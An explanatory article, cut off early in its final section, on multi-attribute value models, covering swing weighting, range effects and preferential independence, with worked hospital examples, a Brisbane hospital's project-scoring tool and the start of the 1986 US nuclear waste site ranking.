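# Multi-attribute value models: weighing competing outcomes on a common scale

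## What a multi-attribute value model is and how one is built

A multi-attribute value model is a formula that combines several outcomes of each option into one number, so that people can rank options that differ in more than one respect. For example, hospital managers choosing a plan for a surgical ward may care about both how fast patients recover and how many beds stay free for emergencies, but the plan with the fastest recovery may not keep the most beds free. The model converts both outcomes to a common scale and adds them. Such models belong to decision analysis, the study of formal methods for making difficult choices. Governments and companies use them to pick sites for large facilities, rank research projects and choose suppliers.

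People need a value model because their objectives often conflict, so that no option is best on all of them. *Tradeoffs under Certainty* (online 2014), a chapter of Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, begins with this problem. In the survey *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), Keeney recalls working with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. If she ordered too little, doctors asked for blood that the hospital did not have. If she ordered too much, some of it passed its legal lifetime, then 21 days in most American hospitals, before anyone used it. A larger stock reduced shortages but increased waste, so she had to decide how much waste she would accept to avoid a given amount of shortage. A trade-off is how much of one thing a person would give up for a stated gain in another.

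### The parts of the model

An objective is something the decision maker wants, such as quick recovery. An attribute is a scale that measures how far an option achieves the objective, such as the average number of days until patients are well enough to go home. Many authors call an attribute a "criterion". Some attributes have a natural unit, like days or beds. Others need a constructed scale, on which the analyst describes each level in words.

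Days of recovery and numbers of beds cannot be added directly because they are in different units. A value function converts the levels of one attribute into value, usually from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. Each attribute has its own value function, so a value of 1 for recovery and a value of 1 for beds need not matter equally. Each attribute's value is therefore multiplied by a weight, which puts it on the common scale. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, compares this weight to an exchange rate between currencies.

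With *n* attributes, the total value of an option is

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ), or in short V = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the option's level on attribute i, and vᵢ and wᵢ are that attribute's value function and weight. By convention the weights sum to 1, so an option with the worst level on every attribute totals 0 and one with the best level on every attribute totals 1. This additive model is the standard form, though others exist, including multiplicative models.

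The formula has two limitations. First, a strong result on one attribute can always make up for a weak result on another. If the managers would refuse any plan that left fewer than three beds free, however much it improved recovery, they should rule out such plans before scoring. Second, the formula treats the outcomes of each option as known. Where risk matters, analysts replace the value function with a utility function, which also captures attitude to risk.

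### The steps of building a model

Morton divides the work into nine steps. The analyst first settles the aims of the exercise, whom to involve and how. The group then lists the options, chooses attributes, scores the options on each attribute and sets the weights. Finally, the analyst calculates each option's total and runs a sensitivity analysis, changing weights or scores to see whether the ranking changes.

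Choosing attributes takes more care than the arithmetic does. An attribute belongs in the model only if the options differ on it, however much people care about the objective behind it. Leaving out something that matters distorts the result, and so does counting the same thing twice. A hospital would double-count if it scored both "days to recovery" and "days in hospital" when the two nearly always coincide. The group should also check for dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If the group has to pick a single option, it can discard any that are dominated.

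Different people should supply the facts and the preferences. Doctors and data should establish how many days patients take to recover under a given plan, while whoever answers for the hospital should decide how many beds a day is worth. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, has experts advise on performance and, in that role, express no preferences. It also keeps money out of the weighted sum. Instead, each option's total benefit is plotted against its cost, and the decision makers judge whether the extra benefit is worth the extra money. Morton has no such rule, and in his main example, the choice of a house, the purchase price is one of four attributes.

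Multi-attribute value models can be used to compare hundreds of options. For *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), Bergup, Finke and colleagues interviewed 16 people with a stake in the energy supply of the Ruhr University Bochum, from building managers to students, about what they wanted from it. The researchers grouped the answers under five broad objectives and defined 11 attributes, including annual investment cost and the number of fuel trucks crossing the campus each year. Twelve of the 16 stated their preferences in a second round, two of them jointly, which gave 11 sets of preferences. The researchers used these to evaluate 691 possible energy systems for the campus.

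### Three plans for a hospital

Suppose a hospital is choosing among three plans, and its managers care only about recovery time and free beds. In this invented example, recovery time across the plans they might consider ranges from 20 days at worst to 10 at best, and free beds range from 5 to 25. Assume for now that both value functions are straight lines, so each day saved adds the same value as any other day, and each extra bed adds the same value as any other bed. A plan with a recovery time of 12 days is eight days better than the worst, out of a possible ten, so its value for recovery is 0.8.

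The weights come from a procedure called swing weighting. The managers imagine the worst possible hospital, with 20 days' recovery and 5 free beds, and choose one attribute to improve from its worst level to its best. They can either cut recovery from 20 days to 10 or raise free beds from 5 to 25. Suppose they choose recovery. The analyst rates this improvement, or swing, at 100 and asks the managers to rate the other swing relative to it. They answer 60. Dividing each rating by their sum, 160, gives weights of 0.625 for recovery and 0.375 for beds.

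| Plan | Recovery (days) | Free beds | Value of recovery | Value of beds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 19 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

For plan A the sum is 0.625 × 0.80 + 0.375 × 0.15, or about 0.56. Plan A comes first and plan C last.

It helps to work out the rate at which the model trades one attribute for another, because people can judge that rate more easily than a weight. One day of recovery is a tenth of its range, so it contributes 0.0625 to the total. One bed is a twentieth of its range and contributes 0.01875. A day is therefore worth about 3.3 beds. If the managers find that rate absurd, something went wrong when they rated the swings.

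The same check can be reversed to find the weights in the first place. The analyst asks managers how far recovery time would have to fall from 20 days to be exactly as valuable as the whole swing in beds. Managers who rated the recovery and bed swings at 100 and 60 should answer 14 days, because six tenths of the recovery swing should match the full swing in beds. Morton calls this method trade-off weighting. It needs an attribute that varies continuously, and its advantage is that nobody has to express a feeling as a percentage.

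Three plans can also be compared without a formula, using the "even swaps" method. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, by Bouyssou and Pirlot, demonstrates it on a consultant's choice of office. The decision maker adjusts the options on paper, without making them more or less attractive overall, until they differ in only one respect. Here, all three plans can be adjusted to a recovery time of 15 days. Plan A's recovery time becomes three days longer, for which the managers would want 10 more beds, so the plan is equivalent to one with 15 days and 18 beds. Plan C's becomes four days shorter, for which they would give up about 13 beds, leaving 11. Plan B stays at 15 beds. The order is A, B, C, as before. A formula still works when there are 691 options or when a new one is proposed after the meeting, whereas even swaps requires another round of difficult questions for each new option.

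Plan A stays first unless the managers' rating of the swing in beds rises from 60 to above about 86, when plan B overtakes it. Plan C takes the lead at about 89. The managers therefore don't need to settle whether the right figure is 55 or 75. In other cases, a modest change in the weights changes which option wins. The British government note *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) contains an example with four attributes in which the leading option beats the runner-up by 85 points to 78.5. If the second attribute's weight rises from 50 to 60 percent and two of the other weights fall to compensate, the runner-up wins by half a point.

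### Why a weight means nothing without a range

Now suppose someone widens the range for recovery to run from 10 days to 30, perhaps because a slower plan might be added. Plans A, B and C do not change, but their values for recovery become 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55. A recovery time of 12 days, for example, now has a value of 0.90 because it is 18 days better than the worst level on a 20-day range. If the managers keep their old weights because they think recovery is as important as before, the ranking reverses.

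| Range for recovery | Swing ratings (recovery, beds) | Weights | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Beds worth one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 days | 100, 60 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 3.3 |
| 10 to 30 days | 100, 60 (not reassessed) | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| 10 to 30 days | 200, 60 | 0.769, 0.231 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 3.3 |

The last column shows why the ranking reversed. Spreading the same weight over twice as many days halves the value of each day. By keeping the old weights, the managers imply that a day of recovery is worth 1.7 beds, although they had earlier judged it to be worth 3.3. To correct this, they need to repeat the swing question for the new range. A cut from 30 days to 10 is twice the old cut, so with a straight-line value function it is worth twice as much, and scores 200 against 60 for beds. The weights become 0.769 and 0.231,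 which restores the old trade-off between days and beds and the old ranking.

The question "How important is recovery compared with free beds?" therefore has no answer that a model could use, because importance is meaningless without a range for each attribute. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to set weights by asking whether one attribute is more important than another. Morton gives the example of asking whether saving money or saving lives matters more. People will answer, but the question is ill-formed. A proper question names the amounts, such as how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a stated number of lives.

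If every car a family is considering buying has nearly the same safety rating, the swing from worst to best is tiny. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* advises giving safety a much lower weight than the other attributes in this case, even if the family cares a great deal about safety, because it does little to distinguish these cars. A low weight for safety still looks bad in a published table, so Morton suggests speaking of the weight of the swing, which at least makes clear what the number measures.

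Ranges should therefore be fixed before anyone discusses weights. A range can run from the worst available option to the best, or it can cover a wider span that the group judges relevant in advance. The wider span is safer if the list of options may change, because adding or dropping an extreme option would otherwise move an end point and make the old weights wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people do adjust their weights when a range changes.

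The ratio between two totals depends on where the zero is set. In the first row of the table, plan A's total is about a third higher than plan C's, but in the last row it is only 13 percent higher, although the preferences are the same. The ratio between differences does not depend on the zero, so in both rows the gap from A to B is about 0.7 times the gap from B to C. The Government Analysis Function therefore warns analysts against concluding from a chart of totals that one option has "twice the benefit" of another.

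### Finding the shape of a value function

The value functions were drawn as straight lines for convenience. The first few free beds beyond the minimum probably matter more to a hospital than the last few, because they keep emergency patients out of the corridor. If so, the value function for beds should rise steeply at first and flatten later.

Analysts usually find such a curve by looking for midpoints in value. The worst level, 5 beds, has a value of 0, and the best, 25, has a value of 1. The analyst asks the managers what number of beds would make going from 5 to that number exactly as good as going from that number to 25. If the curve were a straight line, the answer would be 15. If the managers say 12, then 12 beds have a value of 0.5. The analyst splits each half the same way. If going from 5 to 8 is as good as going from 8 to 12, then 8 beds have a value of 0.25. If the midpoint in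 value between 12 and 25 is 17, then 17 beds have a value of 0.75. Five points are usually enough to draw the curve, and joining them with straight lines is good enough.

The shape of a value function can matter as much as a dispute over weights. On this curve, the value of plan A's 8 beds rises from 0.15 to 0.25, that of plan B's 15 beds from 0.50 to 0.65, and that of plan C's 24 beds only from 0.95 to 0.97. The weights stay the same because the swing is still from 5 to 25 beds. The new totals are 0.59 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.43 for C. The order is unchanged, but plan B is now closer to A and would overtake it if the managers rated the swing in beds above 75, compared with 86 on the straight line.

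The rate of exchange between days of recovery and free beds now depends on how many beds are free. A day of recovery is worth two beds to a hospital with between 5 and 8 free, and more than five beds to one with 17 or more. The additive model allows this because each attribute's value can be a nonlinear function of its own level.

The midpoint questions ask people how strongly they prefer one improvement to another, and some economists doubt that the answers mean anything, since no choice could reveal them. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked him such a question, he would ask what it meant. Trade-offs alone can produce the same curve, with a fixed stretch of recovery time, say a day and a half, as the unit. Starting from 5 free beds, how many beds would the hospital need to make up for recovery that is a day and a half slower? The managers answer 8. Asked the same question starting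 from 8, they answer 12, then 17 and then 25 as the starting point moves up each time. Each of the four steps makes up for the same loss of recovery time, so the steps are equal in value and mark the quarter points of the curve. They also give the weight of beds relative to recovery. Together they are worth six days, or six tenths of the ten-day range for recovery, which matches the ratio of 60 to 100 from the swing question.

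Theorists call such a series a standard sequence. Analysts seldom use one in practice, because respondents must say exactly when they would be indifferent between two imaginary hospitals. Bouyssou and Pirlot also point out that an error in the first answer carries over into all the later ones.

### When adding is justified

The standard sequence comes from conjoint measurement, the theory of when preferences among things with several attributes can be represented on numerical scales. The economist Gérard Debreu laid its foundations in 1960, as did the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in a joint 1964 paper. Keeney and Raiffa then made it a practical tool for decision analysts. The theory's most relevant result here is a short list of conditions under which an additive model can represent a person's preferences.

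With three or more attributes the central condition is mutual preferential independence. Keeney defines the basic idea for a pair: two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if preferences between combinations of the two do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. The independence is mutual when the same holds for every group of attributes in the model. As Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the theorem, an additive value function then exists, and without the condition it does not. (The theorem also assumes, among other technical matters, that the attributes vary finely enough for exact matches between gains and losses to exist.)

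The hospital's model can fail if a third attribute is added. Suppose the managers also score each plan on the number of nurses available to care for patients in the free beds. When there are plenty of nurses, the managers will accept a recovery that takes a day longer in return for three or four more beds. When there are only enough nurses for five beds, a sixth bed is unusable, and the managers would not accept even an extra hour of recovery to get it. The trade-off between recovery and beds depends on the number of nurses, so preferential independence fails. An additive model would still give the full score for beds to a plan with 25 beds and no nurses.

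When the value of one attribute depends on another, it is usually best to choose better attributes. The hospital needs both a nurse and a bed to admit someone, and a single attribute, "free beds with a nurse to staff them", measures that directly. Morton describes a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but hardly cares about the second once she has the first. She wants somewhere to exercise, so one attribute for that solves the problem. This is not always possible. The value of extra years of life depends on the person's health during them, so health economists multiply the two.

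In a workshop, the failure tends to show up when someone is asked how many beds one day is worth, answers "it depends", and names another attribute. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts never to dismiss this answer.

Preferential independence is a condition on people's preferences, but it is easily confused with causal independence between attributes. The theorem allows performance on one attribute to directly influence performance on another, although *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* tells analysts that it should not. Faster recovery frees beds, for example, and the two may vary together from plan to plan without harming the model, as long as the managers' trade-offs do not change. But if the managers value quick recovery partly because it frees beds, and the formula also includes free beds separately, they will count the same benefit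 twice.

With two attributes, preferential independence requires only that fewer days of recovery are better whatever the number of beds, and that more beds are better whatever the number of days. Even this weak condition can fail. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so that no ranking of wines holds across main courses. An additive model also requires a further condition on trade-offs: if two gains in beds are equal when measured against one stretch of recovery time, they must be equal when measured against any other. Suppose that when recovery takes 12 days, the hospital's managers would accept at most a day and a half more in return for going from 5 beds to 8, and the same for going from 8 to 12. Suppose too that when recovery takes 17 days, they would again accept at most a day and a half more for going from 5 to 8. For the additive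 model to hold, they must then accept the same for going from 8 to 12.

Each of the first three statements can be written as an equation between two sums of weighted values. Adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first gives the fourth statement, so anyone whose preferences fit an additive model must satisfy the condition. It is called the corresponding trade-offs condition, and closely related forms are named after Thomsen and Reidemeister. It is much harder to prove that the condition is also sufficient, together with independence and the technical assumptions. Real managers could well violate it. If a hospital's patients stay 17 days, its manager may care more about the step from 8 beds to 12 than the step from 5 to 8, because each occupied bed takes so long to come free.

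Using midpoint questions also requires difference independence, which means that the size of an improvement on one attribute is the same whatever the levels of the others. Many practitioners assume this without noticing. Preferential independence guarantees that some additive model exists, but without difference independence, its curves may not be the ones people draw when they answer midpoint questions while ignoring the other attributes. James Smith at first doubted that the extra assumption was needed, but his co-author James Dyer persuaded him, and they wrote their article as a record of the argument.

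One example is a person who values better health more the longer the life in which to enjoy it. This person's trade-offs satisfy preferential independence. On a health scale from 0.2 to 1, the person would naturally name 0.6 as the midpoint, but the additive model needs the midpoint given by the trade-off method, which is about 0.45. Starting from a life of 50 years, the person would give up 40 years to raise health from 0.2 to about 0.45, and the same 40 to raise it from there to 1. An analyst who used 0.6 in the additive model could rank the options wrongly, even though the person answered honestly and preferential independence held.

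Smith and Dyer reduce the theory to two checks for use in practice. For the hospital, the analyst would first ask whether the number of beds that a day of recovery time is worth changes with anything else in the model. The analyst would then ask whether going from 5 beds to 12 feels like a bigger improvement when recovery is slow than when it is fast.

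## A Brisbane hospital scores twelve projects on beds, patients and money

The Royal Brisbane and Women's Hospital is a public teaching hospital in Australia with 900 beds and more than 6,000 staff. Its executives had to choose among projects with very different expected benefits, such as more available beds, extra income or fewer falls. In *Development and pilot of a multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) tool*, Blythe, Naidoo and colleagues (2019) describe a spreadsheet they developed with the executive board to compare such projects and piloted on twelve of them. The spreadsheet is an additive model with six attributes. Both its weights and its scales were set using shortcuts, and the published figures are detailed enough to work out the effects of those shortcuts.

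### From raw data to points

Each project gets between 0 and 2 points on each attribute.

| Attribute | What the analyst records | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cash return | Profit divided by cost | 0.3 |
| Capacity | Bed-days freed per week, with a separate formula for added beds | 0.1 |
| Patient outcomes | Evidence of better quality of life (0 to 2), evidence of greater satisfaction (0 to 2), better access to care (0 or 1) | 0.3 |
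| Safety | How many of 16 hospital-acquired conditions, such as falls and pressure ulcers, the project addresses | 0.15 |
| Training and research | 0 for neither, 1 for one of them, 2 for both | 0.075 |
| Organisational risk | From 2 for a low chance of a minor problem down to 0 for a high chance of a serious one | 0.075 |

For the first four attributes, the analyst divides a project's raw figure by the highest in the pool and multiplies by 2, so the best project always gets 2 points. To set the weights, the executives ranked the attributes by priority, with cash return and patient outcomes joint first, safety second, capacity third, and training and risk joint fourth. Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the rank. The six reciprocals (1, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/4) add up to 10/3, and dividing each by that total gives a weight of 0.3 to each attribute ranked first and 0.1 to capacity.

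One of the twelve projects, EPICentre, is a unit for faster triage. It costs $1.1 million a year (all amounts are in Australian dollars) and brings in no cash. It shortens the stays of about 39 patients a week by some five hours each, which frees 8.6 bed-days a week. The best project scores 35.7 on this measure, so EPICentre gets 2 × 8.6/35.7, or 0.48 points, for capacity. For patient outcomes, it gets 1 raw point for quality of life, because there is no direct evidence, 2 for satisfaction, which rose in a pilot survey, and 1 for better access. No project has a higher raw total than these 4 points, so EPICentre gets the full 2. It also reduces four hospital-acquired conditions, and the best project reduces five, so it gets 1.6 for safety.

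The ES Pod, a recovery unit for low-risk surgery, costs $3.75 million over five years and brings in $4.91 million. That is a profit of 31 cents per dollar spent, compared with $1.21 for the best project. It makes room for 3.4 more intensive care patients a week. It gets 3 raw points for patient outcomes. One is for better access, and the other two are for quality of life and satisfaction, which get 1 point each because there is no evidence on either.

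| Attribute | EPICentre points | Weighted | ES Pod points | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash return | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Capacity | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Patient outcomes | 2 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Safety | 1.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Training and research | 2 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Organisational risk | 1.5 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| **Total** | | **1.15** | | **0.87** |

### Twelve projects in order of cost per point

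The analyst then divides each project's net cost by its total score to get a cost per point. Blythe and colleagues recommend accepting every project that saves money or costs nothing, provided it does not harm patients. The hospital would then fund the remaining projects in order of cost per point, lowest first, until the budget runs out.

| Project | Net cost ($m) | Points | Cost per point ($m) |
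|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy funding change | −7.19 | 1.05 | −6.86 |
| In-house chemotherapy supply | −0.98 | 0.48 | −2.05 |
| ES Pod | −1.16 | 0.87 | −1.32 |
| Functional independence measurement | −1.29 | 1.13 | −1.15 |
| Clinical nurse/facilitator | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Outpatient antibiotics | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Social worker support | 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| Tracheotomy management team | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
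| Vascular access education | 1.82 | 0.47 | 3.84 |
| Eat Walk Engage | 5.06 | 1.13 | 4.49 |
| EPICentre | 5.28 | 1.15 | 4.59 |
| Epilepsy surgical centre | 10.48 | 0.60 | 17.46 |

Seven of the projects cost money, and sorting them by price alone would have produced the same order, so in this round the six attributes did not change the order in which the hospital would fund them. The most expensive costs about 21 times as much as the cheapest, while their points differ by a factor of less than 2.5, so the differences in cost outweigh the differences in points.

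Cash return could not have changed it, despite its joint-highest weight. The hospital accepts any profitable project whatever its score, because its net cost is negative, and the other seven projects all score 0 on cash return. For the profitable projects, the same money counts in both the points and the cost. The Government Analysis Function's rule of keeping money out of the weighted sum avoids this double counting.

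Cost per point also puts the money-saving projects in the wrong order. Functional independence measurement saves more than the ES Pod and earns more points, but ranks below it because dividing a saving by more points gives a smaller saving per point. This is harmless as long as the hospital accepts every such project. But Blythe and colleagues point out that a ward may have the staff time for only four projects a year, and then the order would matter.

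Working down the list also does not always gain the most points. With $8.1 million, the hospital would fund the four cheapest of the seven for $4.8 million, gaining 3.03 points, and stop because it could not afford Eat Walk Engage. If it skipped vascular access education, it could fund Eat Walk Engage and gain 3.68 points.

### How many bed-days one step in patient outcomes is worth

The weights and scales imply a trade-off between patient outcomes and beds. The best project has 4 raw points for outcomes, so one more raw point adds 2 × 1/4 × 0.3, or 0.15, to a project's total. One more bed-day freed per week adds 2 × 1/35.7 × 0.1, or about 0.0056. One raw point for outcomes therefore counts as much as freeing about 27 bed-days a week, which is nearly four beds kept free all year.

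Converting bed days to money makes that easier to judge. In *What is a hospital bed day worth?* (Page, Barnett and Graves, 2017), 37 chief executives of large Australian public hospitals said they would pay, on average, $216 to free up a ward bed for a day and $436 for an intensive care bed. At the ward rate, one step in outcomes is worth about $300,000 a year. At $800 a day, a typical accounting cost for a ward bed, it would be worth $1.1 million. Page and colleagues prefer the lower rate because most of the cost of a bed is fixed, so emptying it saves little cash.

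The $300,000 figure results from the executives' ranking, the reciprocal formula and the best projects in the pool. Executives could reasonably think it too much or too little for a step such as shorter waiting times, but the paper does not report that anyone asked them about it.

The capacity formula also contains an odd trade-off. It counts a bed-day saved by shorter stays as 1, but divides added bed-days by the unit's average length of stay. In intensive care, where the average stay is 3.3 days, an added bed-day counts as only 0.3, even though the chief executives valued a day in intensive care at twice a day on a ward.

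### When a new project reorders the old ones

The figure of 27 bed-days holds only for this pool of projects. If the tracheotomy team and the social worker project withdrew, EPICentre would have the highest capacity figure, 8.6. Freeing 8.6 bed-days would then earn the full 2 points, and one step in outcomes would be worth only about 6.5 bed-days a week, even though nobody had changed their mind about beds or patients.

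Adding a project can also change the order of the existing ones. Suppose someone proposes a project that addresses eight hospital-acquired conditions. Eat Walk Engage, which addresses five, drops from the full 2 points for safety to 1.25, while EPICentre drops from 1.6 to 1. Eat Walk Engage loses more, and its cost per point rises to $4.99 million, just above EPICentre's $4.98 million. With a budget of $10.1 million, the hospital could afford only one of them after funding the four cheaper projects. It would now choose EPICentre instead of Eat Walk Engage, even if the new project were too expensive to fund.

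Decision analysts call this rank reversal, and it features in a long dispute over another method, the analytic hierarchy process. Fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents it here. Aires and Salgado (2022) did this in *A Multi-Criteria Approach to Assess the Performance*, which compared Brazil's public health system in six cities. They ran every scale from 0 to 10, whatever the cities' actual results, so that adding a city could not reorder the others. The Brisbane hospital could have fixed its capacity scale in the same way, from 0 to, say, 50 bed-days a week.

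### Points for evidence instead of benefit

The outcomes scale measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the benefit, a problem that fixed ends would not solve. A project gets 2 points for quality of life if a meta-analysis or a trial at several sites shows an improvement, 1 if there is no reputable evidence, and 0 if there is clear evidence of harm or of no effect. A small but well-proven benefit therefore scores higher than a large one that nobody has tested. The score does not depend on how many patients benefit, and a project shown to have no effect scores the same as one shown to do harm.

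The projects differ greatly in what they offer patients, so the analyst would need to multiply the probability that each benefit is real by the size of that benefit. If every project offered a benefit of the same size, the scale would make some sense, because the points could stand for a rough probability of zero, one half or one that the benefit is real.

Six of the twelve projects have 2 raw points for outcomes. A project gets 2 points if nobody has studied its effect on patients and it does not improve access. One of the six, a change in how chemotherapy is funded, scores 0.30 for patient outcomes, more than the 0.24 that EPICentre scores for reducing four hospital-acquired conditions.

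The standard of evidence also leaves room for judgement. Blythe and colleagues say that evidence on satisfaction must meet the same standard as evidence on quality of life, yet EPICentre got 2 points for satisfaction based on a pilot survey. With 1 point, its total would have been 1.00 instead of 1.15.

### Turning a ranking into weights

The reciprocal formula is decades old. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, tested it along with several alternatives. For the attribute ranked i among n attributes, the weight is

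wᵢ = (1/i) / (1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

The best-known alternative is the rank-order centroid, the average of all sets of weights that fit the ranking:

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n).

With six attributes and no ties, the centroid weights are 0.408, 0.242, 0.158, 0.103, 0.061 and 0.028. Rank sum, a simpler formula, makes the weights fall in equal steps, in the proportions 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Sum reciprocal, a more recent formula, adds 1/i to (n + 1 − i)/n and rescales the results to sum to 1. The four formulas give quite different trade-offs for the Brisbane ranking. In the last three rows, tied attributes share the average weight of the places they occupy.

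| Formula | Weight of outcomes | Weight of capacity | Bed-days a week worth one step in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal, as used in Brisbane | 0.300 | 0.100 | 27 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.325 | 0.103 | 28 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.280 | 0.126 | 20 |
| Rank sum | 0.262 | 0.143 | 16 |

The ranking implies only that outcomes should weigh more than capacity, and any figure above about nine bed-days satisfies that. But all four formulas put the seven projects that cost money in the same order, because their costs differ so much.

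Researchers usually test such formulas by simulation. A computer draws a random set of "true" weights and gives the formula only their order, which the formula converts into a new set of weights. The computer then draws random values for the options and checks whether the same option scores highest under both sets. The hit rate is the share of trials in which it does. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) found that three rank-based formulas did surprisingly well and that the centroid was the most accurate.

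*A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2016) shows that the centroid's lead depends on how the computer draws the true weights. Barron and Barrett's method draws them as if a person were dividing 100 points among the attributes, and centroid weights are exactly the average of weights drawn that way. If the simulated person instead rates each attribute freely and the computer then rescales the ratings, as in swing weighting, rank sum beats the centroid. With six attributes and six options, the centroid's hit rate is 84.8 percent under the first assumption and 80.1 percent under the second. Sum reciprocal is steadier, at 83.1 and 85.1 percent.

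Reciprocal weights do worse as problems grow. In one set of runs in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025), reciprocal weights gave the right winner 80 percent of the time with six attributes and six options, compared with 84 percent for sum reciprocal weights. With twelve of each, the figures were 70 and 81 percent. *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023), a survey of the field, calls reciprocal weights generally less effective than later methods.

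Evidence from real people's weights supports the same conclusion. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited for actual decisions. Sum reciprocal came closest on average, and the centroid did relatively poorly. In an early study, Stillwell and Edwards took experts' weights for seven attributes of six hypothetical nuclear waste sites and checked how well simpler weights reproduced the resulting order. Rank-sum weights ordered 14 of the 15 pairs of sites correctly and equal weights 13, but reciprocal weights only 10.

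Equal weights are still a poor default. In an example from Stillwell and Edwards, a buyer discards every car that another one dominates, leaving four. These cars have different strengths, so the choice depends heavily on the weights. With true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best car scores 78.7, but the one the buyer would choose using equal weights scores 65.1. In Brisbane, equal weights would have moved EPICentre ahead of Eat Walk Engage.

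All these tests assume that the ranking matches the order of the true weights. Goodwin (2019) makes clear in *Supporting multiattribute decisions in scenario planning using a simple method* that people have to rank swings for this to hold. In the nuclear waste example, the sites covered only 22.5 percent of the scale on one attribute, so Stillwell and Edwards cut its weight in proportion before ranking it. The Brisbane executives ranked the attributes as general priorities before anyone had scored the projects, so a hit rate of 80 percent is weak evidence about their case.

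### What swing weighting would have asked

The worst possible project in Brisbane would make no profit, free no beds, address no hospital-acquired conditions, offer no training or research, carry a high risk of serious trouble and do nothing for patients. The executives would have had to choose which of these to improve first. They could, for instance, increase the bed-days freed from zero to 35.7 a week, which is about five beds, or the number of hospital-acquired conditions addressed from zero to five.

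Suppose they chose patient outcomes. With that swing rated at 100, the Brisbane weights imply ratings of 33 for the swing in capacity, 50 for safety, and 25 each for training and risk. The executives might well have rated the capacity swing of five extra beds at 60, which would make one step in outcomes worth 15 bed-days a week instead of 27. The analyst could check this by asking them how many extra bed-days a week would be as good as shorter waiting times.

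The executives could not have answered such questions with the scales they had. The scale for patient outcomes runs from evidence of no benefit to evidence of some benefit, and nobody can value that swing without knowing how large the benefit is. The ends of the scales also depended on projects that the analyst had yet to score. Blythe and colleagues acknowledge that their weights, unlike swing weights, ignore the size of the change.

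Aires and Salgado used swing weighting, in which people judge which improvement matters most. But they report asking two health specialists which attribute was the most important.

### The case for a rough tool

The hospital previously used a regional evaluation framework that produced long reports and took a lot of staff time. The new tool is an Excel spreadsheet, and anyone who disputes a project's ranking can find the number that determined it. When politicians insist on a project, the executives can still plot its cost and points alongside those of the other projects. According to the British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a department ranking its own projects would use a simpler model than a country choosing an airport site.

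The executives also agree on the weights before the analyst scores any projects, and keep them until that funding round ends. Otherwise, someone with a favourite project could argue for weights that helped it. Blythe and colleagues want an impartial person to do the scoring for the same reason, and warn that selective use of evidence could lend "a veneer of credibility to subjective opinions". They describe the tool as a guide to use alongside other information.

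Goodwin also cites an argument for using ranks. In 1994 the psychologists Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron defended "heroic approximation" on the grounds that simple questions get more reliable answers, which can outweigh the errors of a crude model. However, *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (Jia, Fischer and Dyer, 1998) reports simulations in which judgements of the ratios between weights, even with random errors, could beat rankings.

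With only six attributes, ranking the swings instead of rating them saves the executives very little work, because once they had chosen the most valuable swing, they would need to rate only five others. They could do this before the analyst scored any projects, as long as the hospital had fixed the ends of the scales and rewritten the outcomes scale to describe actual benefits to patients.

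## Ranking five sites for US nuclear waste, 1986

In 1986 the US Department of Energy ranked five possible sites for burying the country's most radioactive waste. It published the trade-offs it used for nearly everything it compared, including deaths, whereas the Brisbane executives never stated how many bed-days a step in patient outcomes was worth. Larichev and Olson, in *High Level Waste Repository Selection*, call the analysis probably the best known of all multiple-criteria studies. The department then recommended three sites, but they were not the top three in its ranking.

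### What the department had to decide

The Department of Energy planned to bury spent fuel from nuclear power stations in tunnels 1,000 to 4,000 feet underground, then seal the tunnels. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required it to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the President for "characterisation", in which engineers sink shafts and test the rock. It would then choose one site to build on. The Department of Energy (1986) expected characterisation to cost more than $500 million per site, and Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste*, put it at up to $1 billion.

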